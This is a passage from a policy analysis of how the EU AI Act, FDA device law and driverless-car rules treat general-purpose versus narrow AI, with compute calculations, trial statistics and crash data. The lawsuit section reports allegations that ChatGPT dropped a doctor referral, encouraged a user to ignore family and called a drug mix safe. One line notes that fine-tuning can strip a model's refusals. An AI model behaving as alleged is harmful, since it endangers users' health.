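The chess and weather models are easy cases because they clearly produce neither language nor pictures. The transcription and music models pass the test, and only the override excludes them. Applying the override requires judging whether a model does a narrow set of tasks, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary. That judgement is easy for transcription but harder for a model that translates between 200 languages, a case the guidelines don't discuss. Such a model does one task if translation counts as a single task, and 39,800 if translating from each language into each other language counts separately. Most people would probably call it narrow, but the definition doesn't settle whether it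 is.

The Commission also applies its own wording loosely. It says that a model for sharpening images passes the test because it can generate images, though the condition mentions only images generated from text. The loose reading doesn't change the outcome here, because the override excludes the sharpening model anyway, but a developer with a less obvious case would have reason to worry.

The examples of overrides only remove models from the rules. AlphaFold 3 shows why an example of bringing one in would help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as general-purpose, but it predicts molecular structures, so it would fail the test. To include it, the Commission would have to argue that its uses in biology amount to a wide range of distinct tasks. The protein-design model ESM3 raises the same difficulty. The term "systemic risk" covers only general-purpose models, so if these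 models are not general-purpose, they cannot pose systemic risk in the Act's sense, however much computing power went into them and however dangerous their outputs might be.

### Estimating the training compute

For many large language models, a developer can estimate the training compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter needs about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it.

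To find how much text takes a model with one billion parameters to the threshold, put in the known values:

10²³ = 6 × 10⁹ × D

D ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

That is about 17 trillion tokens. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would reach 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the threshold for systemic risk.

A small model can meet the compute condition when a larger one does not, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Among the real but unnamed models that the European Commission used to set the threshold, one has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ operations, enough to meet the condition. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² operations, too few to meet it.

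Developers can instead work from their hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. One image model needed 200,000 chip-hours. At 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, the calculation is:

200,000 × 3,600 × 300 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³

The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so this model's developer could honestly report a figure above or below the threshold.

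Developers must count computation differently for the Commission's two thresholds. For the 10²³ threshold, they count only computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, they must also count computation used to generate private training data with another model, including any samples they discarded. They can leave out failed experiments that only taught the researchers something.

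They can also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. This seems a more serious gap, because a distilled model can acquire some of the abilities of a model that took far more compute to train, and its official compute figure won't include that training.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

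Companies often fine-tune a general-purpose model that someone else built. The Act doesn't say when such a company takes on a provider's duties itself, so the European Commission addressed this in its guidelines. In principle, the company takes on those duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

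Take the railway that fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about tickets. Suppose the original has 10 billion parameters and took 10²⁴ operations to train, so a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²³. The railway trains it further on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 5 million tokens:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁶ = 3 × 10¹⁷

The railway would have to do about a million times more training to become the provider. If a company doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't.

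The limit is a fraction because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation. A fixed limit would apply to a modification of a large model but not to the same modification of a small one.

A company whose modification is large enough to cross the threshold usually has to document only its changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must meet all the duties for systemic risk, because the Commission thinks the original developer couldn't have foreseen what such a large modification would do. The Commission expects few modifications to be this large for now.

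The rule's weakness is that a model's danger depends on what it learned, which the amount of training compute doesn't measure. A short round of fine-tuning that teaches a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could change its risk considerably while using far less than a third of the original model's training compute.

The result is sensible for the railway. The original developer keeps the duties for the model, and the railway's duties depend on what its chatbot does, so nobody has to decide whether the finished chatbot is narrow or general. Because answering questions about tickets is not a high-risk use, the railway mainly has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

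### The threshold for systemic risk

A developer whose model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning this, which may be before training starts. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than one would expect from that figure and so poses no systemic risk. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It will not accept an argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers those safeguards part of the developer's duties.

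The Act also lets the European Commission place a general-purpose model in this group when its training compute is below the threshold, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, mentions a model's reach in the EU market as one reason to do so. The threshold is therefore less rigid than California's 10²⁶, which has no such adjustment in either direction.

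The 10²⁵ threshold was still unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, which also lets the Commission adjust it as technology develops. The Act compares a model's capabilities with those of "the most advanced models", and that standard rises every year. As training runs grow, more models will pass 10²⁵ without being close to the most advanced. Their developers will then have to argue for exemptions one at a time, or the Commission will have to raise the threshold.

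### Definitions in other countries

Few governments have tried to define general-purpose AI this closely. Schwab and colleagues found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals on the subject in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, as of July 2026. Of these, 59 (58%) contain provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it.

Just over two-thirds of the 52 existing definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Eighteen define only "generative AI", by the text, images or other content it produces. These definitions would cover narrow models like the music generator in the Commission's examples.

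Only the EU's definitions include all six features that Schwab and colleagues looked for, such as scale, variety of tasks and use as a base for other systems. The researchers acknowledge that they drew these features partly from the AI Act, which makes the full match less significant.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition. In fifteen of these, a developer can only compare its model with a written description or a list of content types. The EU and South Korea also have a capability trigger and a power to designate particular models. South Korea sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure and the same as California's. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would fall well below the Korean threshold.

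South Korea also considers how or where people use the model, which the EU leaves to its separate rules on high-risk uses. Korean risk-management duties can apply to companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk uses shortly before the first of them were due to start, but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

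| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Systems and models already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | Must comply by August 2027 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 | Mostly exempt until their design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | Mostly exempt until their design changes significantly |

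The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, have it withdrawn from the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

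For the next year, then, the developer of a large language model can be fined under the Act for neglecting its duties, but the developer of a credit-scoring system does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The Act's bans and most of its transparency rules already apply, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and lenders must still obey other laws on credit and discrimination.

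The European Parliament and Council officially attribute the delay to missing technical standards, not to narrow systems being safer. The standards are meant to show developers how to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and robustness, but the bodies writing them were late. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities and procedures for checking systems. Without the standards or these arrangements, compliance would have cost companies more than legislators had expected.

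The lack of national authorities explains more of the difference than the lack of standards does. One office in Brussels can supervise the providers of general-purpose models, but the rules for high-risk uses need working authorities across the EU. Missing standards cannot be the whole explanation, because general-purpose models have no official EU standards either, and the EU went ahead with duties for their providers anyway. Schwab and colleagues note that the most detailed safety rules for these models are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it.

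### A delay or a looser standard

The Omnibus mostly delays the rules for high-risk systems that first go on sale after the new dates. It keeps the main requirements, and the European Parliament and Council say they do not intend to reduce the level of protection.

The change can be permanent for a system that goes on sale before then. The Act has always exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission (2025) gave the cut-off as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moves it to the new starting dates, so any listed system launched in the intervening sixteen months can now qualify for the exemption.

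The exemption also covers later copies. If a company sells its first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original dates, the same system would have had to meet them from its first day on sale. However, systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The effect of this exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change of design. Lenders retrain their models as the economy changes, and if regulators treat retraining as a change of design, few credit-scoring systems will stay exempt for long. If they don't, companies have a reason to launch early and leave the design alone. General-purpose models get no such exemption, and those released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027 even if nobody changes them.

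The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into machinery law, where the Commission must write requirements with a consistent level of protection by August 2028. But it bans AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Many "nudification" apps have no other function, so some of the narrowest AI products on the market are now subject to a ban, the strictest kind of rule in the Act.

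The amendment most likely to shrink the high-risk category changes the definition of a safety component. The European Parliament and Council thought the old definition risked covering more systems than their dangers justified. The new one depends largely on the purpose the provider states. AI performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for convenience, efficiency or better performance. For example, software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but software that only shortens the wait for the lift does not.

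## Why a single-purpose medical device can face stricter rules than a chatbot

American medical-device law depends on a product's stated purpose, as does the EU's new definition of a safety component. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, calls this the product's intended use. Suppose two companies use the same code in phone apps that measure a heartbeat. If one sells its app to joggers and the other advertises its app for detecting a dangerous heart rhythm, the FDA will normally review only the second.

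A company with a single-purpose medical product can hardly avoid stating its purpose, because nobody would buy it otherwise. The maker of a general chatbot can leave medicine out of its advertising and still have millions of customers who ask about their symptoms.

### How the FDA decides what evidence to ask for

Once a product counts as a device, the FDA puts it in one of three classes according to its risk. Most class I products, such as elastic bandages, reach the market without a review. For class II, the maker usually has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, a procedure called 510(k) clearance. For class III, which includes pacemakers, the FDA normally expects clinical trials. If a new kind of product has low or moderate risk but no equivalent on the market, its maker can use a separate route called De Novo classification and supply evidence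 that doesn't depend on a comparison with an earlier device.

The evidence required for software depends on its intended use. Software that reminds people to book an eye test needs much less evidence than software that tells them whether their eyes are healthy. The FDA can look beyond the label to determine intended use. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that even lower-risk software can come under the agency's oversight if its advertising or functions suggest clinical decision-making or refer to a disease.

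### A device that looks for one eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Doctors recommend a yearly eye examination because early treatment prevents most of the vision loss, but many patients are never examined. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, which lets an ordinary clinic do the screening. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing a specialist or retesting in 12 months, without a doctor checking the images first.

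The maker had to test the system on patients. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes but no history of diabetic retinopathy, enrolled at primary care clinics. Clinic staff ran the AI system after a standard training course. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without relying on the software. The investigators then compared the system's results with the centre's grades.

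The targets, fixed in advance, were a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system catches) above 85% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) above 82.5%. The system scored 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity, and it got usable images from 96.1% of patients. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure might be slightly below the target.

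About 24% of the participants in the analysis had the disease. In a group of 1,000 patients with the same mix and usable images, those scores would produce roughly these results:

| | Referred to a specialist | Told to retest in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 238 patients with the disease | 208 | 30 |
| 762 patients without it | 71 | 691 |

The system would miss about one diseased patient in eight, and about a quarter of its referrals would be unnecessary. The FDA accepted this much risk, presumably because many of these patients would otherwise have had no examination at all. Its standard was strict about evidence. Before selling the product, the maker had to measure its error rates on real patients in the kind of clinic that would use it.

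The permission also lets health care providers use the system only to detect more-than-mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes. For the system to look for glaucoma in the same photographs, the company would need new evidence and a new authorisation. Rivals have had to do similar work. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of a competing product, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

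Most AI devices face an easier review than the retinopathy system did. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on an earlier version of the agency's list, of which 1,195 (96%) had come through 510(k) clearance, which often requires no new trial on patients. The retinopathy system's review was therefore near the strict end of the range for narrow medical AI. But the maker of a 510(k) device still has to give the FDA some evidence about a defined task before selling it.

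### How a chatbot avoids the same rules

Suppose a woman with diabetes has blurred vision and asks a general chatbot whether she needs to see an eye doctor. The chatbot asks how long the blurring has lasted, suggests that her blood sugar may be fluctuating and tells her it will probably pass. This is close to a screening result, but the chatbot's developer can still stay outside device law.

1. It sells the chatbot as an assistant for writing, study and everyday questions, and its terms tell users not to rely on it for diagnosis. No disease appears in the intended use, so the FDA has little basis for calling the product a device.
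2. If the developer wants to advertise health features, it can keep to "general wellness", such as sleep, diet and exercise. The FDA leaves low-risk wellness products alone as long as their makers avoid claims about particular diseases.
3. Since the product is not a device, it has no risk class, and the developer owes the FDA no trial, no error rate and no reports of injuries.

OpenAI came close to the line between a chatbot and a medical device in January 2026, when it opened a health section in ChatGPT. The company said that hundreds of millions of people were already asking ChatGPT about health every week, and that the new section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

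Another exclusion covers software that supports clinical decisions, but it wouldn't help with the woman's question. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a device if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works from medical information such as patient records or guidelines, makes its recommendations to a health professional, and lets the professional check the reasons for them. The retinopathy system doesn't qualify because it analyses images, and a chatbot that advises patients doesn't qualify because its recommendations don't go to a health professional. The chatbot is exempt only because its developer makes no medical claims for it. If the developer openly advertised it for diagnosing eye disease, it would need authorisation like any other device.

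### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions. The National Law Review reported that, under the new wellness policy, the agency will not focus its oversight on products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria. A company can now market a wristband that estimates blood pressure as a wellness product, if it doesn't claim that the wristband detects hypertension.

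The FDA has loosened its decision-support guidance on software for doctors. In the 2022 version, the agency generally expected such software to offer a list of options. It now says it won't enforce device rules against a program for giving a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This helps companies that sell language models to hospitals, and it may also help the makers of some software that scores hospital patients for risk.

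Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI, and that the agency took the unusual step of issuing both without asking for public comment. Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* concludes that the documents add some flexibility but are not wholesale revisions. The changes probably matter little for a general chatbot that talks to patients, since it could already avoid device law by making no medical claim.

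### No authorised device uses a language model

By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices, from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of them uses generative AI or runs on a large language model. Language models do give medical advice, but they are absent from the list mostly because companies have chosen to sell them outside the FDA-regulated market. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". In 2024, for example, Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that turns a user's readings into wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no FDA submission.

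The FDA is considering what to require of companies that do come forward. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) analyses. The FDA's paper would rate each function by how independently the software acts and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong answer. The device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, even if another company built the model inside it. But the FDA's paper does not specify which generative functions count as devices, and a general chatbot's treatment depends on that.

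In the paper, the FDA also considers accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. It is considering "competency-based assessment" instead, modelled on the examination and supervision of doctors. This is practical, but it reverses the argument for requiring less evidence for narrow systems, since a general device might now need less evidence before sale because there is too much to test. Whether patients are worse off depends on how good the monitoring is, and Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be.

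The FDA received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported the two-part risk rating in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wanted software that doesn't meet the statutory definition of a device to remain excluded. Hospital and doctor groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for how generative AI devices perform, as Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

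The boundary causes most concern in mental health. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its November 2025 meeting to generative devices, and experts there worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that nearly a quarter of language-model users in one survey had used a model for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The company Limbic, which openly provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent, has joined a supervised FDA pilot that lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. General chatbots that people use for the same purpose are not in any supervised programme.

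### What happens when patients ask

The difference in rules would matter less if chatbots gave consistently good advice. The most informative test so far is a randomised study from the Oxford Internet Institute, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 and discussed in ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. Researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used their usual methods, such as a web search.

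When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. Users often left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

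The participants were only pretending to be ill, and all three models are now well out of date. Newer models may ask better questions. Still, most of the loss occurred in the conversation, so a high score on a medical exam would not have revealed it. The retinopathy trial avoided this problem by testing the whole procedure, including the clinic staff who took the photographs.

The control group also complicates the case against chatbots. People without a chatbot did no worse than people with one, but they didn't do well either, and device law doesn't regulate web searches. On this evidence, a chatbot of that generation added little to what patients already had, but that doesn't show that banning chatbots from answering medical questions would have made anyone safer.

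### A loophole or a reference book

On one reading, these rules give general AI the looser standard by accident. The definition of a device assumes that a product with medical effects will have a medical purpose. That was a fair assumption when a company had to build a separate product for each purpose, but a general model can have medical effects without a medical purpose. The developer of the eye-screening system must run a trial to test one question, while the developer of the chatbot has no such duty, even though the chatbot takes an unlimited number of questions and has many more users. The rules also create a bad incentive, since a company that says exactly what its product can do takes on costs that a vaguer company avoids.

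Wang and colleagues would reply that this applies use-based regulation poorly, and they would have a point. The woman with blurred vision did use the chatbot for a medical purpose. Device law depends on the use the seller declares, and declared and actual use differ when one product has thousands of uses. A rule could instead apply once a developer knows that people regularly ask for a certain kind of medical advice. It needn't require a trial for every possible question. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent, realistic conversations about blurred vision without one dangerous answer would show that such answers occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Testing on that scale is practical for the most common complaints, though someone would have to choose them and define "dangerous".

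Another view is that a chatbot resembles a medical encyclopedia. People have long looked up their symptoms, and no government makes publishers run clinical trials. Most questions are harmless, many patients can't easily see a doctor, and requiring approval before release could take away a useful source of information. Someone hurt by a company's carelessness can sue.

Comparing a chatbot to an encyclopedia has two weaknesses. The first is that an expert can check an encyclopedia page once for all its readers, but a chatbot writes a new answer in each private conversation, based on that person's details. The second, larger weakness is that American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The appeals court held that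 the publisher was not liable, because the law of defective products did not cover the ideas in a book and the publisher had no duty to check them. If a chatbot is like a reference book, its developer might escape liability as well as regulation, so anyone who wants to rely on lawsuits has to argue that a chatbot is more like a product than a book.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In July 2026 a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine (MLex, *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges*, 2026). He alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first told him to see a doctor, but dropped this warning in later conversations and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get help (eMarketer,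 *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*).

The broader test began on 14 October 2026, when the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts, as Florida had done in June. Their main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa's petition also accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings. It cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for younger users and wants to work with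 states on industry-wide policies (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

These suits partly support the second reading. A state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a medical device, and it can cover medical advice, suicide and fraud in one case, which no device regulator could. Lawyers can also demand internal documents that the FDA has never asked for. If the states win, other developers will have a strong financial reason to be careful.

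But the suits came almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, and they depend on people having already been hurt. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, cited that harm as his reason for acting without waiting for Congress. The suits also rest mainly on consumer-protection law, so they depend heavily on what OpenAI said about safety. A company could reduce its legal risk by improving its advice or simply by promising less. Under device law, too, a company benefits from saying less about what its product is for.

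Lawsuits are also more likely to expose some injuries than others. If someone dies soon after a conversation with a chatbot, the family may sue and use the transcript as evidence. If a chatbot wrongly reassures thousands of people with diabetes about their eyes, some will lose part of their sight years later, and few will connect the loss with a conversation they have forgotten. The retinopathy trial was designed to count such false reassurances.

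Besides compensation, the states are asking judges to order changes to how ChatGPT operates, and some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The eight courts could each set different rules for future conduct.

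A product can face more than one kind of control. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of the retinopathy system went through FDA review and also accepts contractual liability for the system's errors in place of the doctors who use it.

When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit, she quoted a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Bird said the attorneys general refused to accept that, Opsahl reports. Yet the FDA accepted a device that misses about one case in eight, and was probably right to. The agency knew that rate when it decided, and OpenAI has never had to give it a comparable figure for ChatGPT.

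## How driverless cars are approved for limited conditions

The maker of a medical device states what its product is for, but the maker of a driverless car must also state where, when and how fast the car can drive itself, and what it will do when those conditions no longer hold. The conditions are called the car's operational design domain, which is probably the most exact definition of a narrow system in any current rulebook.

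Under the EU's approval rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer sets the limits within which a driverless car can operate. These can cover area, time of day, weather and type of road. The car must monitor conditions, including rain, fog, light and lane markings, and anticipate when it is about to leave those limits. If it reaches a limit, it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means slowing to a stop in the safest place available. It can't set off again until its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Few other narrow systems have a duty like this. A credit-scoring model, for example, will usually score an applicant unlike anyone in its training data without any warning.

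Domains can differ a lot even within one city. In September 2021 California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, run a commercial driverless service on certain San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in nothing worse than light rain and light fog. On the same day it gave Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, parts of two counties, roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, and rain as well as light fog. (Waymo still had safety drivers in its cars under that permit.)

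The industry's scale of automation treats a car with such limits as Level 4. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could, and none exists yet, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund.)

### What regulators ask for

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is safer than the average, which includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposed ten principles for applying the test. Most describe good driving, such as anticipating hazards and taking care around children. Under the ninth, a car should drive itself only within the limits it was designed for and have a plan for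 when it might exceed them.

The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few driverless cars to produce statistically meaningful results before approval. Officials will instead judge how a car drives, much as an examiner judges a learner driver.

Under EU rules, a driverless car must pose no more risk than a manually driven vehicle doing comparable work under the same operating conditions. It must also pass specific tests, such as avoiding a pedestrian who walks across its path in plain view, at any speed up to 60 km/h. Inspectors check the manufacturer's evidence and safety management as well as the car, and the manufacturer must keep reporting after approval.

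Until this year, manufacturers could register only 1,500 vehicles of each driverless type a year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that cap for one use, automated parking, because the technology was ready for mass production. A self-parking car can go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with any person or object in its path, whereas the general rules allow for some unavoidable crashes. So the narrowest kind of driving was allowed to expand under a stricter performance requirement, which is feasible because a car at parking speed can nearly always stop.

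Other countries may soon have similar rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they centre on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, rather than a single performance number. According to a United Nations notice (2026), a draft regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July 2026.

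The United States does more of its checking after driverless cars are on the road. No federal agency approves a driving system beforehand, though states such as California require permits. Since 2021 companies have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate and force a recall. For example, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation into the crash.

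### How many miles would prove it

The rule of three shows why regulators don't simply ask for a clean record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The distance a fleet must drive without a death, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, is:

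3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years just to show that the cars were no worse than average. Kalra and Paddock calculated that reliably demonstrating a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles of driving.

The EU regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers can use another measure if they justify it. By the same rule, a company would need 30 million hours without a death to show it met this limit. With 1,500 registered vehicles each driving twelve hours a day, that would take more than four and a half years. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, so the European figure is nearly three times as strict as the American average.

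Even 275 million clean miles on dry streets in Phoenix would be poor evidence that a car can drive safely in Denver snow. Software updates raise the same problem, because a company that updates its cars every few weeks never drives 275 million miles with one version.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the obvious company to test against these numbers because it publishes its mileage. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They were in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The trade newsletter EVwire gives the number of crashes avoided, which can be used to estimate how many happened.

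| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Involving Waymo cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |

Chance can't explain a gap this large, even though Waymo had only three serious crashes. Its true rate is very probably below nine such crashes over the same distance.

Deaths are harder to assess. At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles during the summer of 2026. But at least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving its driverless cars, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. In each case a human driver or rider ran into the Waymo car. The national death rate includes people killed in crashes of every kind, so leaving these deaths out would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. Counting two deaths raises the required distance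 from 275 million to about 580 million miles.

Waymo produced the figures in the table, which leaves them open to question, but IIHS also made its own comparison. Using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, it found 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. Injury crashes were down 81%, very close to Waymo's figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

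IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because no law requires companies to disclose it. Other operators don't disclose theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, but that can't show how often crashes happen. The comparison with human drivers is also uncertain, because people fail to report around half of all crashes. The IIHS researchers therefore had to judge which of the 736 driverless and supervised crashes in their data a person would have reported, and they kept 22%. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

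The results also depend on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's safety page uses a benchmark for surface streets, which doesn't cover freeways. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars have better safety equipment. To account for this, a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles also compared Waymo with recent models driven by humans. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims in that comparison.

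Taken together, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than average drivers where Waymo operates. This doesn't directly answer the British question, because nobody has measured the crash rate of careful and competent drivers alone.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

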